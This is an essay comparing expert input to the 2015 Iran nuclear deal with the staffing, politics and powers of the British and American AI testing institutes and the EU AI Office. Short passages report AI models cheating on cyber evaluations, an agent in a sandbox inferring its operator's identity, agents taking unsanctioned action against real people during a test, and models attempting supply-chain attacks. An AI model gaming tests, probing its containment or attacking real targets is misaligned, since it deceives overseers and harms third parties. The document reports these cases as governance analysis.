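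The most awkward site was Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran wanted to keep it open, and the United States wanted it to stop being a threat. Over dinner in Vienna in the summer of 2014, several American experts wondered what kind of experiment needs to be deep underground, and thought of turning Fordow into a research centre. The following March, staff at Oak Ridge worked from a Friday night into Saturday to check whether some of Fordow's centrifuges could purify elements for medicine instead of enriching uranium.

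The laboratories also checked each other's answers, and Los Alamos was happy to find mistakes in calculations done elsewhere. This was a useful safeguard, because a non-specialist negotiator is unlikely to spot such mistakes.

### From one year to 5,060 centrifuges

Separative work units (SWU) measure a centrifuge's output, accounting for both how much uranium it processes and how far it enriches that uranium. Three numbers determine the breakout time under the deal.

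1. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, by Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA.
2. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1.
3. The American government assumed that each IR-1 produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, as Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, report.

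At 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 machines produce 4,554 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 4,554 gives 1.1 years, or about 13 months.

The negotiators had to work in the other direction, starting from the breakout time. If breakout must take at least a year, all the machines together can produce no more than 5,000 SWU a year, so the number Iran may keep depends on how many SWU each one produces annually. Heinonen and Henderson report that Iran used a figure of only 0.66. They also inferred 1.3 from a public statement by Salehi in 2014.

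| Assumed output of one IR-1 (SWU a year) | Breakout time with 5,060 machines | Machines allowed for a one-year breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (Iran) | 18 months | 7,600 |
| 0.9 (United States, low) | 13 months | 5,600 |
| 1.0 (United States, high) | 12 months | 5,000 |
| 1.3 (inferred from Salehi) | 9 months | 3,800 |

Iran could have kept at least 2,000 more centrifuges under its own figure for the output of each one than under the American figure. That output may have been the assumption that the American expert refused to discuss. The disagreement resembles the dispute of 1959, when each side's formula for the size of an explosion happened to suit its government. This time, however, the negotiators could bargain over the number of centrifuges without agreeing on the output of each.

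The deal had to limit Iran's enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges, because a country that starts with enriched uranium has already done some of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Heinonen calculated that the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running before the deal would need six or seven months to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, but only three months from its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. The deal limited the stock to 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. That amount contains at most 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

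The deal limited Iran's centrifuges for ten years and its stock of enriched uranium for 15. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), an unpublished part of the deal let Iran install better centrifuges after year ten, which would cut breakout time to about four months by year 13.

### The dispute over inspections

Breakout time covers only uranium that inspectors know about. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret sites if it decided to build a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. The deal let the IAEA go anywhere, including military sites, if it had evidence of undeclared nuclear work, but Iran could delay a visit for up to 24 days.

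In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) gave the Senate probably the most careful criticism of this rule. David Albright ran the Institute for Science and International Security and took no position on whether to support the deal. He reported that 24 days was a compromise between Iran, which wanted three months, and other countries, which wanted a few days at most. The IAEA's existing rules for suspicious sites called for access in as little as 24 hours but provided no way to punish a refusal. The new deal added a way to do so, but it also made it easier to delay access.

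Moniz replied, in remarks quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*, that it was "virtually impossible" to clean up a site where nuclear work had taken place. Some evidence supported him. In 2003 Iran spent months cleaning a secret centrifuge workshop called Kalaye Electric but forgot a ventilation duct, where inspectors found enriched uranium. Albright pointed out that Iran had learned from this. It later demolished another suspected site and scraped away the soil, and the IAEA found no nuclear material there.

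The two sides disagreed less than they appeared to in public. Heinonen, another critic, accepted that Iran could not remove all traces of a large facility in three weeks, according to a New York Times report copied by News Sniffer. He worried about smaller jobs, such as making uranium parts for a weapon. Albright thought Iran could also hide a plant with up to a few hundred advanced centrifuges. A plant with 300 centrifuges, each producing 5 SWU a year (the top of the range for Iran's second-generation model), would need more than three years to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb from natural uranium. It would need much less time if Iran secretly supplied it with uranium that was already enriched. How much of this risk to accept was a political judgement, as it had been with small nuclear tests.

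Another argument concerned Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected past weapons work. Iranian technicians collected samples there under the agency's supervision. An article published by the Belfer Center called this a troubling precedent. A reply published by the Arms Control Association argued that the arrangement reduced the risk of contamination from inspectors' clothing, and that several laboratories had to get matching results. The procedure may have been technically sound, but it was hard to defend in public because Iran, the country under suspicion, handled the evidence.

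### From withdrawal to war

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Iran later broke the deal's limits, and by February 2020 its breakout time had fallen to about 3.8 months, according to Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. From April 2021 Iran stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which takes over 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade (Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*).

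By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs. Goldston, a physicist, calculated that bringing all of it to weapons grade would take only 564 SWU. He estimated that one group of 175 newer centrifuges produced 912 SWU a year, so it could have done this in about seven months. Under the deal, 5,060 centrifuges would have needed a year to enrich enough uranium for a single bomb.

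Israel attacked Iran that June, and the United States joined in. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

The next round of negotiations offers a rough comparison with 2015. In February 2026 Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, who both came from the property business, led the American side. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) examined what Witkoff told reporters afterwards. He treated the fuel for a research reactor in Tehran as a hidden step towards a bomb. The IAEA had been tracking this fuel, which contained about 9 kilograms of uranium-235, and Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further. Witkoff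 dismissed Iran's proposal, which was based partly on that reactor's needs.

Any of the laboratory scientists involved in 2015 could have corrected this mistake. Whether a correction would have prevented the war that began on 28 February is much less clear, because the Arms Control Association thinks Trump had probably already decided to attack. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the American delegation still had no nuclear technical expert, while the White House said "a full suite of experts" was supporting the talks (The Steady State's *The Art of No Deal*).

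A ceasefire began on 8 April. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they did not reach an agreement (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the memorandum, to focus on domestic issues (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said talks could resume if Washington was serious.

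Breakout time is now almost impossible to calculate. Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA was due to visit a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked, and has never inspected it. An expert quoted in Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026) says Iran may also have moved centrifuges to a secret site.

### What the negotiators could not secure

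The deal was an executive agreement, so the president could make it without the Senate's approval and a later president could abandon it. Albright urged Congress in 2015 to write the deal's terms into law, but that would have needed votes from a Congress that already distrusted the talks. At a December 2014 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), a senator complained that the United States kept "conceding our positions". Even a treaty might not have lasted, since President Bush left the ABM Treaty on six months' notice.

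The American team still made its domestic problem worse when Moniz said in April 2015 that he expected "anywhere, anytime access" for inspectors. The final text did not provide it, so critics could quote the government's most trusted scientist against his own deal. In August, 29 scientists and engineers, including a designer of the first hydrogen bomb, publicly praised the agreement, but Physics Today's *Prominent scientists and engineers praise Iran nuclear agreement* noted that critics would point to some signatories' ties to the Democratic Party. The deal also lacked the business support that had helped the chemical weapons treaty through the Senate, because most American trade with Iran remained banned.

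Iran's negotiators seem to have managed their own politics better. Salehi had lost eight months to quarrels between Iranian institutions before the first secret meeting with American officials in Oman. By 2015 the president, the foreign minister and the security council were working together, and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was involved in the details. This probably helps explain why Iran kept to the deal while the United States remained in it. But Khamenei had warned Salehi at the start that the Americans never kept their commitments, and the negotiators found no way to protect Iran if the United States broke the deal.

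Both governments protected themselves by making concessions they could reverse. Iran put most of its surplus centrifuges into storage instead of destroying them, and the United States could reimpose its sanctions. The deal might not have happened without these precautions, but they also made it easier to undo.

More politically skilled negotiators might have won more support in Congress or avoided promising too much about inspections, but they could not have controlled who won the 2016 election. Israel was never a party to the deal, so its terms could not have stopped an Israeli attack.

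## The British and American AI testing institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. They worked closely together at first, and in late 2024 they published the results of joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers.

Three years after its founding, the American institute had been renamed twice and had no permanent director. Its budget was about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

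| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department, through its standards agency, NIST |
| Earlier names | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Head in 2026 | Adam Beaumont, interim director | Arvind Raman, acting director since July |
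| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |

Both institutes run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In a simple cyber evaluation, testers hide a short piece of text inside a computer system and see whether the model can break in and find it. In a harder one, the model attacks a simulated network and must complete many steps in the right order.

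A model's score depends heavily on how testers run the evaluation. The British institute, AISI, reports on its blog that models can solve harder tasks when allowed more computing power, so a tester who sets the limit too low will underrate the model. In July 2026 the institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Someone therefore has to read what a model did and decide whether it earned its score, which takes contributory expertise.

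### Staff and money in London

The British institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Its *About* page now lists more than 100 but gives no figure for policy staff. In August 2025, nearly two-thirds of AISI's employees were non-technical, a group that includes operations and strategy staff as well as policy specialists.

The British institute's leaders have varied backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team and advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor.

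No one on this team has to be both the best scientist and the best official. Irving and Summerfield can judge whether a finding is sound, and Leung can take it directly to the prime minister. Some of the leaders used to work for companies whose models the institute tests. Their experience makes the tests more credible, but it also gives anyone who distrusts those companies a reason to doubt the institute's independence.

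The British institute, AISI, receives £66 million a year and had about 250 employees in August 2025. These figures don't show what an engineer earns, because the money also covers grants and other costs, and AISI's *Careers* page gives no salaries. The institute offers recruits other things that few governments can, including privileged access to companies' models, priority use of publicly owned supercomputers and the chance to publish research.

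The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts, but non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules. It mostly looks for experience with large language models, though according to its careers page, some of the most valuable recruits are experts in other fields, such as cybersecurity.

### Hiring outside open competition

British civil servants normally have to win their posts in a fair and open competition, which can take months, but leading AI researchers are used to starting a new job about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates such appointments. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, called "class approvals".

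The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. A class approval applies this exemption to a type of job, so the institute can make several appointments under one set of conditions.

1. The institute's parent department makes a business case. Here it argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.
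2. The commission approves a limited number of appointments and sets conditions on the type of role and the method of selection.
3. The institute assesses the candidates. A typical technical applicant takes a technical interview and a coding test at home, followed by two to four further interviews, one of them with a senior member of staff.
4. The institute reports on how it has used the approval, and the commission checks that it has kept to the conditions.

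The commission raised the limit after the institute improved its reporting, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations. The commission also publishes every exemption it approves for senior posts, at Pay Band 2 and above.

The institute's technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and mid-2026, so the approvals may well have helped. But the commission was describing its own scheme, and it did not report how many people joined this way, how long their recruitment took or how well they performed. The institute also had plenty of money for hiring, which would have made growth easier under any rules.

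Faster hiring probably has drawbacks too. The commission presents exemptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so the institute may face some of the turnover seen at the chemical weapons inspectorate. If it recruits mainly through people its staff already know, it could also hire from only one school of thought, as the ethnography of the AI safety community warned. Coding tests can screen out incompetent candidates, but they won't detect this problem.

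### From a test to a decision

In July 2026 both institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, while American officials were arguing about what to do with models like it. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which anyone would be able to download the model and keep it indefinitely.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published their results about a week after the model's release, before its weights were due out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents this as a joint evaluation. According to AISI's summary, the model trailed the leading American closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

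The testers did not decide what to do about this. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the proposals then circulating in Washington and the officials responsible for them.

- The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, after which Americans would need a licence to use their software.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, and the national cyber director's office had considered a public warning about Chinese AI companies.
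- The White House had considered an executive order requiring any American company that hosted a Chinese model to guarantee its security and accept liability for a breach.

Officials who feared these measures would harm innovation had blocked all three. The argument reopened because Kimi K3 was much better than many of these officials had expected. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, replied that restrictions would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic. When Straight Arrow News described the dispute in late July, the administration had not said whether it would act. It is unclear whether the joint test changed anyone's mind.

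The test could answer only part of the question. It gave some reassurance about cyberattacks, but AISI had recently estimated that leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Whether a lead of a few months is enough is a political judgement, much like deciding how large an undetected nuclear test negotiators could accept. The test also had no bearing on whether American companies should depend on Chinese suppliers.

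Officials need some interactional expertise even to read the institutes' test results. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, the American institute compared models on a scale where 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). If one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance. A model 200 points higher has odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76 per cent chance. An official who assumed that 200 points bring half the improvement of 400 would underestimate this last model, because 200 points add 26 percentage points to the success rate and 400 add 41.

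AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 shows a different division of labour. AISI found that the model, made by Anthropic, was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks. AISI was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on computer security, on how defenders could use advanced AI. Anthropic chose to limit the model to about 40 organisations, and no British official had to approve its release.

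### What the British testers cannot do

AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and agreements with other developers, and it calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". A company that disliked its findings could stop sharing unreleased models. After a model is released, the institute can test it without the developer's help, as it presumably could with Kimi K3, but by then it is too late to delay the release.

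In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) writes that developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous and relevant to real risks. Developers also get useful security advice. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, and its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had found dozens of weaknesses. These included new "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests. A company would much rather have a government tester find these weaknesses than a criminal. It has less reason to welcome a finding that its model is too dangerous to release, and no publicly known finding of that kind has yet tested the voluntary arrangements.

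The institute's access to models also depends on the American government. In June 2026, according to Straight Arrow News, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to end foreign access to its two strongest models for national security reasons. A similar order could in principle shut out British testers even if they had good relations with the company.

AISI is not a regulator, so its influence on government comes from reports, briefings and exercises. Beaumont lists several of these for 2025, including some with national security agencies, but does not connect them to particular decisions. Companies may share more with a tester that cannot punish them. If so, giving the institute regulatory powers could reduce the access its expertise depends on.

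Its staff have also made a serious mistake. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) took what the institute calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had some warning in April, when an agent in one of its sandboxes, which are supposed to be sealed off, worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it.

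AISI published a report on the incident, described its new security measures on 1 October and acknowledged that more work remained. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. More than 100 technical staff had not been enough to contain the test. A body that tests dangerous abilities evidently needs containment specialists as well as people who understand models, and it will need more of them as models improve.

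### Three names and a run of directors

The American institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI.

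The new names changed the work less than Lutnick implied. The centre continued to test models and write guidance, and it still promised to keep AI systems secure. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The British government had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in 2025, and the institute kept growing.

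The leadership was much less stable. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer who had advised the Biden White House on economic policy, left in early 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, whose research at OpenAI and Anthropic had given him contributory expertise in machine learning. According to Straight Arrow News, he held the job for four days.

MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk".

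According to the Commerce Department, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when it selected someone else (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The two accounts differ on whether Burns had really started the job, but the department's version gives no reason for his removal, so it does not contradict the reported one. A government might reasonably worry about letting a recent Anthropic employee judge Anthropic's competitors, but it could have kept him out of particular tests instead. The British institute has filled several senior posts with people from AI companies. Nobody in either account questioned Burns's competence.

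His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He had experience managing research, which Collins and Evans would probably call referred expertise. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the appointment had always been temporary, but the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" in April without mentioning this.

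Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director while keeping that job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

These appointments provide very little evidence about which background makes the best director, because Burns had no time to do anything and Fall had three months, during which the White House was taking over much of the centre's work.

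### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". Companies could volunteer to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before a wider release.

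A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. The centre could still test models and share its findings within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

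NIST lists several documents from after the June instruction, including the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an item on GLM-5.3, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. ABC News's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The most recent document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November. It is draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task, and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

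No assessment on that list from after June concerns a named American model. The halt therefore seems to have been selective, leaving the centre free to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models. AISI kept publishing assessments of American models. In September it released the only public government assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reported that the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

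There are good reasons for some secrecy. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report might show an attacker which model to use and how. The NSA can also compare a model's abilities with classified information about foreign hackers, which NIST's scientists could not safely discuss in public.

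In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, Senator Budd (2026) argued for publication. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential and wanted the agency to work with the centre. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, including the private groups that AI companies hire to look for weaknesses. He also said the centre had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

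Secrecy also makes the results harder to trust. Outside scientists cannot check a classified evaluation for the mistakes that AISI has described, such as giving the model too little computing power or counting a cheat as a success. Secrecy may make recruitment harder too. AISI advertises the chance to publish as a reason to join, and many researchers rely on publications to find their next job.

### Reporting to the White House

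In October the Trump administration put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate its AI policy. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the administration's chief coordinator on AI.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. In November, ABC News said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, so the details are uncertain.

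A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, since the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House all had some part in testing models by then. Supporters also argued that closer contact with the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, which had a budget of only $10 million a year.

Critics feared that political officials might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the president or the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped for nonpartisan experts. No source has given an example of a changed result. But a testing body can lose trust before anyone proves that it has misused its position, as UNSCOM did in Iraq. An informal chain of command makes suspicion harder to answer because outsiders cannot see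 who approved what.

AISI is also close to power. It is inside a government department, its interim director came from an intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer works for the prime minister. But it still publishes critical findings about the leading companies' models under its own name, so readers can judge part of its work for themselves. The American centre's move closer to the White House is more concerning because the centre had already lost much of that protection.

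### How much expertise explains

The American centre's troubles do not seem to have started with a lack of competent people. It worked with AISI on the 2024 joint tests and again on Kimi K3, about three days after Fall's resignation became public. Five large companies agreed to give it access to their models. OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen it, though a company might ask for this partly because it prefers a friendly tester to a strict regulator.

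Money limits what those people can do. If the American centre spent as much per employee as AISI, an eighth of AISI's budget would pay for about 31 people instead of 250. A team that size could test a few models well but would struggle to cover cyberattacks, biology, safeguards and agent behaviour at the same time, let alone build its own tools. More money would probably have produced more evaluations, but it would not have kept Burns in his job or stopped Cairncross from halting publication.

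The British institute's class approvals gave it a legal advantage in hiring. Its legal position is not obviously stronger otherwise, since, like the American centre, it is part of a government department and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The American government has used tougher powers over AI companies, for example in the order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. But those powers belong to other officials, and it is not known whether the centre's tests contributed to the order.

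Political backing best explains why the two institutes fared differently. Both went through a change of government, Britain's in July 2024 and America's in January 2025. The new British government kept the institute's leaders close to the prime minister and paid for more staff. The new American government changed its institute's mission, removed a qualified director within days and gave much of the institute's work to other agencies. Political officials made these decisions, and a stronger technical team could hardly have prevented them.

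A small and troubled CAISI does not prove that the United States tests models badly, because the American government has a great deal of technical expertise elsewhere, above all at the NSA. Moving cyber testing there may have improved it, but the results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell.

The British government has also found it easier to support AISI because most of the companies whose models the institute tests are American. An embarrassing result therefore does British ministers relatively little harm. Their support might weaken if the institute found something alarming in a model that many British jobs or public services depended on.

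Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make the American centre a permanent part of NIST by law. That would make it harder for a commerce secretary to remake it as Lutnick did in 2025. To deal with the problems of 2026, the law would also have to specify who can dismiss the director and which findings the centre may publish, and Congress would still have to fund the centre well enough to hire people.

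## The EU AI Office and its code of practice

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024 against providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand access to a model and punish a refusal, whereas the British and American institutes need a company's consent to test a model before release. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

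WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises the new powers. The Office can request documents, access and evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

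Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Office therefore needs a sound technical finding, but must also show that the company broke a particular legal duty and had a fair chance to reply.

### Which models count as risky

The Act puts heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

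A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) for each token (a small piece of text). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6 × 10^24 and fall below it.

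The computation threshold needed both technical and legal expertise. Machine-learning researchers knew that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Lawyers made the threshold a legal presumption that a model above it is dangerous, which a company can try to rebut. Without that presumption, the Office would have to prove that each model was dangerous before imposing the heavier duties.

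The main objection is that computation is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. A small model can acquire much of a stronger one's ability by learning from its outputs, and a model can perform better by using more computing power while answering. The threshold may therefore miss some dangerous models while covering a growing number of ordinary ones.

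The Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users, and change the threshold. A rule based on test scores would measure danger more directly, but scores depend heavily on how testers run a test, so a company would have many grounds to dispute them in court. The threshold seems reasonable for deciding which models to examine first, but much less reliable for judging how dangerous they are.

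### Technologists, lawyers and the citizenship rule

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). These figures don't separate engineers from lawyers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A bare majority of that unit would be about 20 people, though other teams also have some technologists. The British institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

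The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) seeks technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to work together on cases. For example, if the Office suspected that a company had skipped a safety test, a technologist could judge whether the test was necessary and a lawyer could judge whether skipping it broke the AI Act. A paralegal would keep the evidence in order, and an operations specialist would chase late replies. The Commission hopes to add about 40 enforcement staff in 2027, if the budget allows.

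The technologists can come from fields such as model evaluation, computer chips and economic forecasting. The lawyers need experience of compliance work or investigations in areas such as competition or product safety. The Commission asks both groups to be able to explain complex technical ideas clearly, an ability close to what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

These recruits must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. Their contracts initially last one year and can be extended to six years in total. In late 2025 Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two staff members moved to the British institute that year, though the Office had also recruited people from that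 institute and from Google.

The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how slow hiring could be. The adviser was to oversee the Office's scientific work on general-purpose AI, especially model testing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) gave a basic salary of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month and listed 15 years' professional experience among the requirements. MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission had found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions.

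Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientist closed in December 2024. More than 19 months later, the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office therefore had no lead scientist while it helped produce the code of practice, which came out in July 2025.

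### Sixty outside experts

The Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the Office. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. Members must not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) generally requires one to three experts from each EU country and each of the EU's closest partners.

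Up to a fifth of the panel's members can come from elsewhere, so the Office can consult people it could not employ. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 such members, one short of the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work on policy at OpenAI.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the EU or belong in the systemic-risk group. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for it. The Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its own powers or close the matter. If 20 members agree, the panel can also ask the Office to demand information from a company, but the Office can refuse.

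These rules let outsiders put a danger on the record even if officials would prefer to ignore it. However, the experts are paid only for tasks the Office has requested, so preparing an alert on their own initiative is unpaid. That could discourage the warnings officials are least likely to request.

The Commission still listed Abate as a panel member in November, although he now also advises the Office. This does not obviously break the panel's independence rules, which concern AI companies, but it makes the panel look less separate from the body it is supposed to warn.

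### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The Act requires providers of risky models to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art, but does not specify those methods. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in such details. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups.

| Working group | Chairs |
|---|---|
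| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright lawyer |
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher |
| Technical ways to reduce risks | Yoshua Bengio |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament |

The other eight experts were vice-chairs. About 1,000 participants could comment through workshops and plenary sessions, according to Euronews (2025). The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, but missed the 2 May deadline because, an official said, participants had asked for more time. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

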